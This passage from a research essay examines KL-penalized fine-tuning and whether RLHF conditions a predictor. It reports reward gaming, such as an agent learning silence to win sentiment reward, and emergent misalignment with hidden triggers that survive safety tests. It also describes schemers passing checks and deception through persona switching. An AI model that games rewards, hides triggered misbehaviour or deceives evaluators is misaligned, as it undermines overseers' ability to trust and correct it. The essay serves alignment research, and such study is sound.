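Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns prior weight to every computable model of human behaviour and favours shorter programs. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until a new kind of event occurs, then maximizes reward. If this change adds Δ bits to the program's length, it reduces the prior weight by a factor of at most 2^Δ. The two programs make the same predictions before the event, so data from that period cannot change their relative weight. After the event, the imitator therefore gives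 the reward-maximizing behaviour a weight of at least 2^−Δ, and a policy can adopt that behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 0.69Δ nats.

That KL divergence is the total for the rest of the agent's existence. A Δ of 100 bits would be 69 nats, while Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. Δ is small only if the event has a short description. More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this decline is extremely slow.

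They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral served as the agent's base model and also, unmodified, played a student in conversation with the agent, which played a teacher. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a sentiment classifier. They designed the agent's network so that its total divergence from the base model over a 256-token episode could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats.

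With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more of them, so continuing added little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and over those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

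A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to adopt behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, the base model. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower but silence was at least as common, so developers who watch only the per-token figure would miss this behaviour.

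The experiment does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. A tendency to continue any repeated pattern could explain the result just as well. But the explanation matters little to a developer who relies on the KL penalty, since either way the agent exploited a pattern that the base model readily continues and that people probably would not continue.

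The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every plausible model of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in this set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. KL(πθ‖imitator) is then at least KL(πθ‖people), so a limit on the first also limits the second. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests help from a person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

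### Other penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of w(x) = π(x)/π0(x) over the policy's outputs. An output that the policy makes a million times more likely counts as only 13.8. The chi-squared divergence in effect averages w itself, so the same output counts as a million. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose using the sum of the two divergences as the penalty. The optimum then satisfies

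w(x) + log w(x) = (r(x) − c)/β

for some constant c. Since w averages 1 under the base model, some output has a w of at most 1, and for that output the left side is at most 1. No other reward is more than R higher, so the left side never exceeds 1 + R/β, and neither does w. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, no event can become more than 21 times as likely. The limit under the KL penalty alone was 485 million.

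Chi-squared also fits the way a reward model's errors carry over to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(average of w under π × mean squared error under π0)

Suppose a reward model is wrong by 1 on a one-in-a-million event and perfect elsewhere. Its root-mean-square error under the base model is 0.001. If a policy raises the event's probability to 5%, the reward model's average error under that policy is 0.05, or 50 times larger. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is only 0.49 nats, but the average of w under the policy is about 2,500.

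An example adapted from the same paper shows the effect on the optimum. Half of the base model's answers are a decent default that deserves a reward of 0.5. Two other answers each appear once in 2,000 times, and one deserves 1 and the other 0. All the rest deserve 0. The preference data contain neither rare answer, so the reward model may confuse them and give the worthless one a score of 1:

| Policy | Default answer | Worthless rare answer | Average true reward |
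|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The KL penalty does nearly as well with a well-chosen β, but choosing β well requires knowing how wrong the reward is. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, their method χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs are reasonably common under the base model. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log w with w + log w. The proof assumes that the labels reflect the true reward apart from random variation, so it does not cover a consistent bias such as a preference for flattery, which χPO will learn.

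A strict limit on w also blocks rare successes, because any penalty that depends only on w restricts rare brilliant answers and rare exploits alike. In the earlier example of a problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts, adding the chi-squared term would cut the target's success rate at β = 0.1 from 69% to at most 0.11%.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, another relative of KL, keeps reward from growing without limit for one class of heavy tails. Total variation would be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward under a limit on total variation raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed reward, even when the base model imitates people perfectly.

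### When the base model already misbehaves

All these guarantees depend on the behaviour having a low probability under the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley start from the concern that pretrained models reproduce the offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty in their training data. The prior offers little protection against such behaviour. Suppose that 10% of a base model's answers flatter the user, and the reward model overrates flattery by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 20, so 69% of answers from the target distribution are flattering. An answer with a base probability of one in a million would need a reward advantage of nearly 1.4 to reach a probability of 50%.

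The penalty does little to preserve the bad behaviour either. Removing all the flattering answers and leaving the others in proportion gives a KL divergence of 0.105 nats from the base model. If 90% of the answers were flattering, the divergence would be 2.3 nats. A reward that correctly identifies flattery can therefore suppress it with little divergence, but that information has to come from the reward, because flattery is a normal part of the base model's output.

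*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a less visible version of the problem. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text the world produces, some of which comes from other AI systems. A good predictor has to predict those systems' outputs too, possibly including those of malign systems, and its developers may not know when it is doing so.

Selecting for quality can make this more common. Suppose the model attributes 99.9% of texts in some field to people and 0.1% to AI systems, and that people meet a very high standard once in 100,000 texts while AI systems meet it once in ten. AI systems then account for 91% of the texts that meet the standard. Filtering only for quality has made AI authorship about 900 times as likely. If some of those systems are malign and write equally good text, the filter raises their share by the same factor.

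## Does fine-tuning condition a predictor?

A fine-tuned model can imitate malign AI authors in this way only if it is still a predictor. The strongest safety claim drawn from the inference view rests on the same assumption. Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. Under the hypothesis, fine-tuning on human feedback yields a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than an agent that pursues reward.

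The argument for the claim starts from pretraining, which produces a model of the world's texts. A prompt conditions that model on how a text begins. A reward can condition it on things that are hard to put in a prompt, such as whether readers find an answer accurate. If training with a KL penalty only conditions the model, developers can ask what kind of writer, in what kind of world, would produce text that earns the reward, and choose a different reward if they dislike the answer. They have no such control over an agent with its own goal, which may behave well in training only to protect that goal.

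Hubinger and colleagues also think pretraining is less likely than other kinds of training to produce a deceptive agent. For a model that already represents the world well, predicting the next token is a simple goal, so a deceptive goal would not be much simpler. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and a model gains little at first from representing its own situation.

In 2022, a reader of Korbak's online post made a similar argument against the proposal to put everything people want into the reward. That proposal assumes that people will eventually give good feedback even on tasks like "actually say the truth". The reader replied that anyone who doubts this has a strong reason to stay close to existing text and to make sure the trained model corresponds to a real conditional of the original one.

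The safety claim depends on four premises:

1. The optimum of the training objective is a conditional of the base model.
2. Training gets close to that optimum.
3. The trained network still works like a predictor, including on prompts that training never covered.
4. People can safely use the conditional that results.

The derivation of π* supports the first premise, at least for yes-or-no rewards and a small β. The second is much less certain, because many trained models don't preserve the relative odds of equally rewarded answers. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues take this loss of variety as a hint that fine-tuned models may also depart from the posterior in more dangerous ways.

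Hubinger and colleagues also need their argument for the KL penalty to cover early stopping, which some developers use instead and for which the theorem doesn't hold. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, at the same KL divergence, an explicit penalty gave more proxy reward than early stopping but no more true reward. Hubinger and colleagues infer that the form of regularization may not matter much, but the difference in proxy reward shows that the two methods reach different policies.

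Even when training succeeds, strong optimization makes it hard to say that the policy predicts what any real writer would produce. Suppose a policy writes 2,000-token solutions and diverges from the base model by 0.1 nats per token, or 200 nats in all. The solutions it typically writes then have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ under the base model. The policy may still be an exact reweighting of the base model, but no amount of pretraining text could have tested the base model's probabilities at that scale.

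### What the formula leaves open

Even a perfect match with π* would reveal little about how the network works, because the objective depends only on output probabilities. One network could reach the right probabilities by predicting what a helpful person would write, and another by working out which answers will get it deployed. If both assign the same probabilities on every training prompt, they score the same, but they may behave differently on other prompts.

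Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which reward training could turn a predictor into an agent. First, a model that predicts people needs some machinery for simulating how they plan, and training on a narrow task might keep that machinery and discard the rest of the simulation. Second, a simple goal, combined with the ability to work out what earns reward, might take up less of the network's capacity than a description of exactly the right helpful character. Capacity matters here because fine-tuning has to store the conditional in the parameters, whereas a prompt supplies it as input. Mixing pretraining text into the reward training would help preserve the simulation, as would a KL penalty, but both would help less if the simple goal is the more compact solution.

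Experiments on generalization can test whether a network still works like a predictor. Suppose the base model treats each reply as the work of one of several types of author. Let w(h) be the probability of type h, and let p(x | h) be the probability that this type would write x. Then

π0(x) = the sum over h of w(h) · p(x | h)

Reweighting by reward changes the probability of each type to

new w(h) = w(h) · Z(h)/Z

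where Z(h) is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over texts by authors of type h. Types that tend to earn more reward become more likely.

This calculation gives each prompt its own target, so the optimum for coding prompts does not determine how the model should answer a question about history. If a predictor instead attributed all the replies to a single assistant, evidence about that assistant's character would add up across prompts and affect the predictor's answers on every subject. Unlike the formula for π*, the conditioning account therefore predicts that narrow training should change unrelated behaviour, making it more like that of the kind of person who would do the narrow task.

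### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found such a change in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary Python tasks. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that, in a control experiment, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

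We would expect both results from a predictor, since someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's code is probably malicious, while someone who supplies examples for a course probably isn't. In the main rival account, the breadth is a by-product of optimization. Training moves the network in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour. This account doesn't obviously predict that the stated purpose of the code should matter. But the control can't rule it out, because changing the prompt also changes the gradients.

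*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested the two accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model had a small set of internal directions common to four unrelated domains of misaligned behaviour. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised its rate to up to 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradient instead of the activations left the rate at 26.6%, which is evidence against the by-product account.

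Other teams traced the effect to pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found individual features that could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how aligned a model's answers to test questions would be after narrow training, using its activations on those questions before that training. This worked even with activations from the purely pretrained model.

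These results suggest that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already represents, but not that it selects among them according to the evidence for each. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the optimizer than the narrow one. The same measurements fit their view, because a direction that pretraining has already built may be easy for the optimizer to follow.

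*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a finding that is hard to explain by conditioning alone. After harmful narrow training, models distinguished less sharply between the characters they were told to play, and their answers varied more when they were asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. Learning that the assistant is probably malicious should change the weights w(h) but leave each p(x | h) unchanged. This training seems to have made the models worse at playing the characters as well as changing the characters' probabilities.

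### When the prompt requests the behaviour

If fine-tuning works by updating on evidence, then changing what the examples imply about the assistant should change what the model learns. Suppose that, without being asked, an ordinary assistant would insert a security flaw in one task out of 1,000, and a malicious one would do so in half of them. Seeing such a flaw multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 500. Now suppose the user asks for the flaw, and the ordinary assistant complies 95% of the time and the malicious one 90%. The same flaw then slightly lowers those odds.

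Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, they prompt the model with an instruction that elicits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction for testing. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English during testing but still often used capitals.

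They then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: one of insecure code, one of reward hacking, and one of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors also worked. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention them had no such effect, so the benefit did not come merely from adding a system prompt.

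The conditioning account explains these results well, though the results on unpopular tastes show how flexible it is. Few people would consider liking bad recorder music evidence of malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still "perceives" malign intent in such answers, but they don't measure that perception independently of the misalignment it is supposed to explain.

Their own explanation of inoculation also fits the rival account. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, the training examples are less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found, as both accounts predict, that prompts which elicited the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning inoculated against it better.

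A two-stage experiment by Tan and colleagues gave a mixed result. They first taught a Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and another called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with either "You are Alice" or "You are Bob" in the prompt. Naming Bob suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, so a fact learned only through training could serve as an inoculation. Naming Alice had a much weaker effect on capitals. A predictor that had learned both facts equally well should have responded to both names.

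### Triggers and their meaning

Developers rarely train a model on harmful examples alone. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the trained models general questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
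|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, they trained models on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, but never when the prompt mentioned a road trip instead. Further training on benign conversations did not remove such triggers. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in response to coding cues after 10,000 benign examples.

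A predictor could produce this pattern. The mixed data are strong evidence against an assistant that is always malicious, but they fit one that is malicious only when it writes code or discusses fish. The pattern is a problem for safety testing even if the conditioning account is correct, because a model can pass every standard test and still have learned a character that behaves harmfully when triggered.

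Prompts with the opposite meaning are harder for the account to explain. Tan and colleagues report that "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code, even though a reader who learns that an assistant writes secure code should think better of it. (Their introduction gives the prompt as "You write insecure code", which would be less surprising.) On three datasets, Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, acted as triggers.

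Later work supports the same conclusion. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the setting in which a model learned to misbehave. A negated version of the prompt containing this word often still elicited misbehaviour, although the effect's strength varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when it produced internal activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than the text alone did. These models seem to have associated the behaviour with a type of cue more than with the cue's meaning, as we might expect from gradient training but not from an ideal reader.

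### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Reward hacking matters in practice because RL can produce it without anyone writing harmful examples. The conditioning account predicts that a model that learns to cheat on tests will come to resemble a dishonest person, so it may deceive people or endorse harm even when this brings no reward. An agent that pursues reward should instead cheat wherever cheating increases its reward, and it would have no particular reason to endorse harm.

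Training on Tan and colleagues' reward-hacking dataset produced broad misalignment, while training on a closely matched control dataset without the hacking did not. This favours the conditioning account. However, the training was supervised, so the model imitated finished examples of cheating and never received a reward for it. Such an experiment has little chance of producing an agent that seeks reward.

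Evidence from RL is more relevant here, but there is less of it. Dubiński and colleagues, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production RLVR. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model could remain misaligned in particular contexts after further RLHF training. To get closer to RL conditions, Dubiński and colleagues repeated their supervised experiments with examples the model had generated itself, and separately with written reasoning. Each change reduced the misalignment that triggers could elicit, but neither eliminated it.

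None of these supervised experiments used the KL-regularized objective from the earlier sections. They are evidence about whether fine-tuning in general acts like conditioning, and they don't measure how close any policy came to π*.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, is the most developed recent version of the conditioning account. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter public statement, *persona selection model*, adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

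Marks and colleagues distinguish their proposal from a stricter view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which each training example raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted it and the model remains a pure predictor. They judge this view somewhat too strong for the evidence. One reason is an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a dice problem, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

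A predictor that had learned only about the Assistant's character should still expect a fair coin. The result resembles the gamble in the section on RL, where reweighting whole histories by reward made lucky outcomes more likely. Perhaps training taught the model to predict conversations that go well for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also suggest that the Assistant's preferences may leak into other characters, or that the network as a whole may have acquired preferences.

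Evidence from inside the models is similarly mixed. Lu and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found that the direction distinguishing the Assistant from other characters already exists in pretrained models. But post-trained models have some new features, many of them related to refusals or the chat format. These new features made up less than 1% of the total in one study cited in *the persona selection model*, the forum version of the post. Even a small share could matter, since a few features could control which character the model plays.

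A commenter there objected that the account could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if emergent misalignment had never appeared, supporters could have said the model had correctly inferred carelessness. Marks replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary mistakes, and that the account only requires them to make malice more likely.

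They disagree about whether a malicious or a careless author is more likely to write the training examples. Suppose 1% of authors are malicious and the rest are careless. If a malicious author is twice as likely as a careless one to write each example, ten independent examples by the same author raise the probability of malice to 91%. If a careless author is twice as likely to write each one, ten examples lower it to 0.001%. The ratio between these likelihoods matters more than the initial 1%, and researchers could estimate it before training. They could describe each type of author to the base model, measure the probability it then assigns to the training code, and use the result to predict which datasets will cause broad misalignment. Correct predictions on new datasets would be much better evidence than explanations offered afterwards.

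Commenters also disagreed about heavier RL. One argued that large amounts of it would gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training gives a network more opportunity to develop goals of its own, and note that networks have learned superhuman chess from random starting parameters without any human examples. Their impression is that the persona model did not become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they give no measurement of this.

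### Which author earns the reward?

If fine-tuning does produce a conditional, we still need to know which one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". Similarly, training on human ratings of beauty might yield beautiful pictures or pictures by someone who flatters the raters. They recommend basing rewards on the logarithm of an estimated probability, or at least keeping them bounded. This makes the size of the update easier to interpret, but it can't distinguish between two authors who write the same text.

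The formula for w(h) shows when the ambiguity becomes dangerous. If honest and scheming authors earn the same rewards, their relative odds stay the same. But a capable schemer who wants to pass might do better than an honest author who sometimes makes mistakes. If the schemer passes 99% of checks and the honest author passes 90%, each check passed multiplies the schemer's odds by 1.1. The exact optimum treats prompts separately, so the shift for any one prompt is no larger than that. If the model instead attributes all its replies to one author, passing 100 independent checks multiplies the odds by about 13,800, enough to raise the probability of a schemer from 1 in 10,000 to 58%. The inference across prompts that would make a model's character predictable would also strengthen this selection.

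Selecting for quality, as in the previous section, can also lead a predictor to imitate an AI. Hubinger and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI improves. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. The predictor could imitate a malign AI even if its training data contains none, because it only has to consider such an AI possible.

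This limits how much developers can safely ask for. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to people solving some problem this year, and one in 10,000 to a malign AI already existing and being able to publish a convincing solution. If the AI would certainly publish it, then conditioning on a convincing solution gives a 99% probability that the AI wrote it. Developers can't exclude that possibility by asking for a genuine solution, because they can condition only on what the model could observe, such as a text that experts praise. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only for work that people could plausibly do, or describing a world in which advanced AI is less likely. They concede that if the model assigns some probability to a malign AI already existing, no description of the future can reduce the probability of a malign AI below that level.

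A system can deceive people even if none of the characters it plays is deceptive. The forum version of *the persona selection model* gives the example of a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know about them, but the user gets a false impression of what the system knows.

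Stories about AI seem to influence how assistants behave. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. They doubt that anything in its later training would have encouraged that goal. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of malign AI to pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of benign AI made it behave better.

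The conditioning account predicts this effect because a posterior depends on its prior. If reward training mostly built a new agent, the added stories should matter less as that training continued. Repeating the experiment with increasing amounts of RL would show whether their influence lasts.
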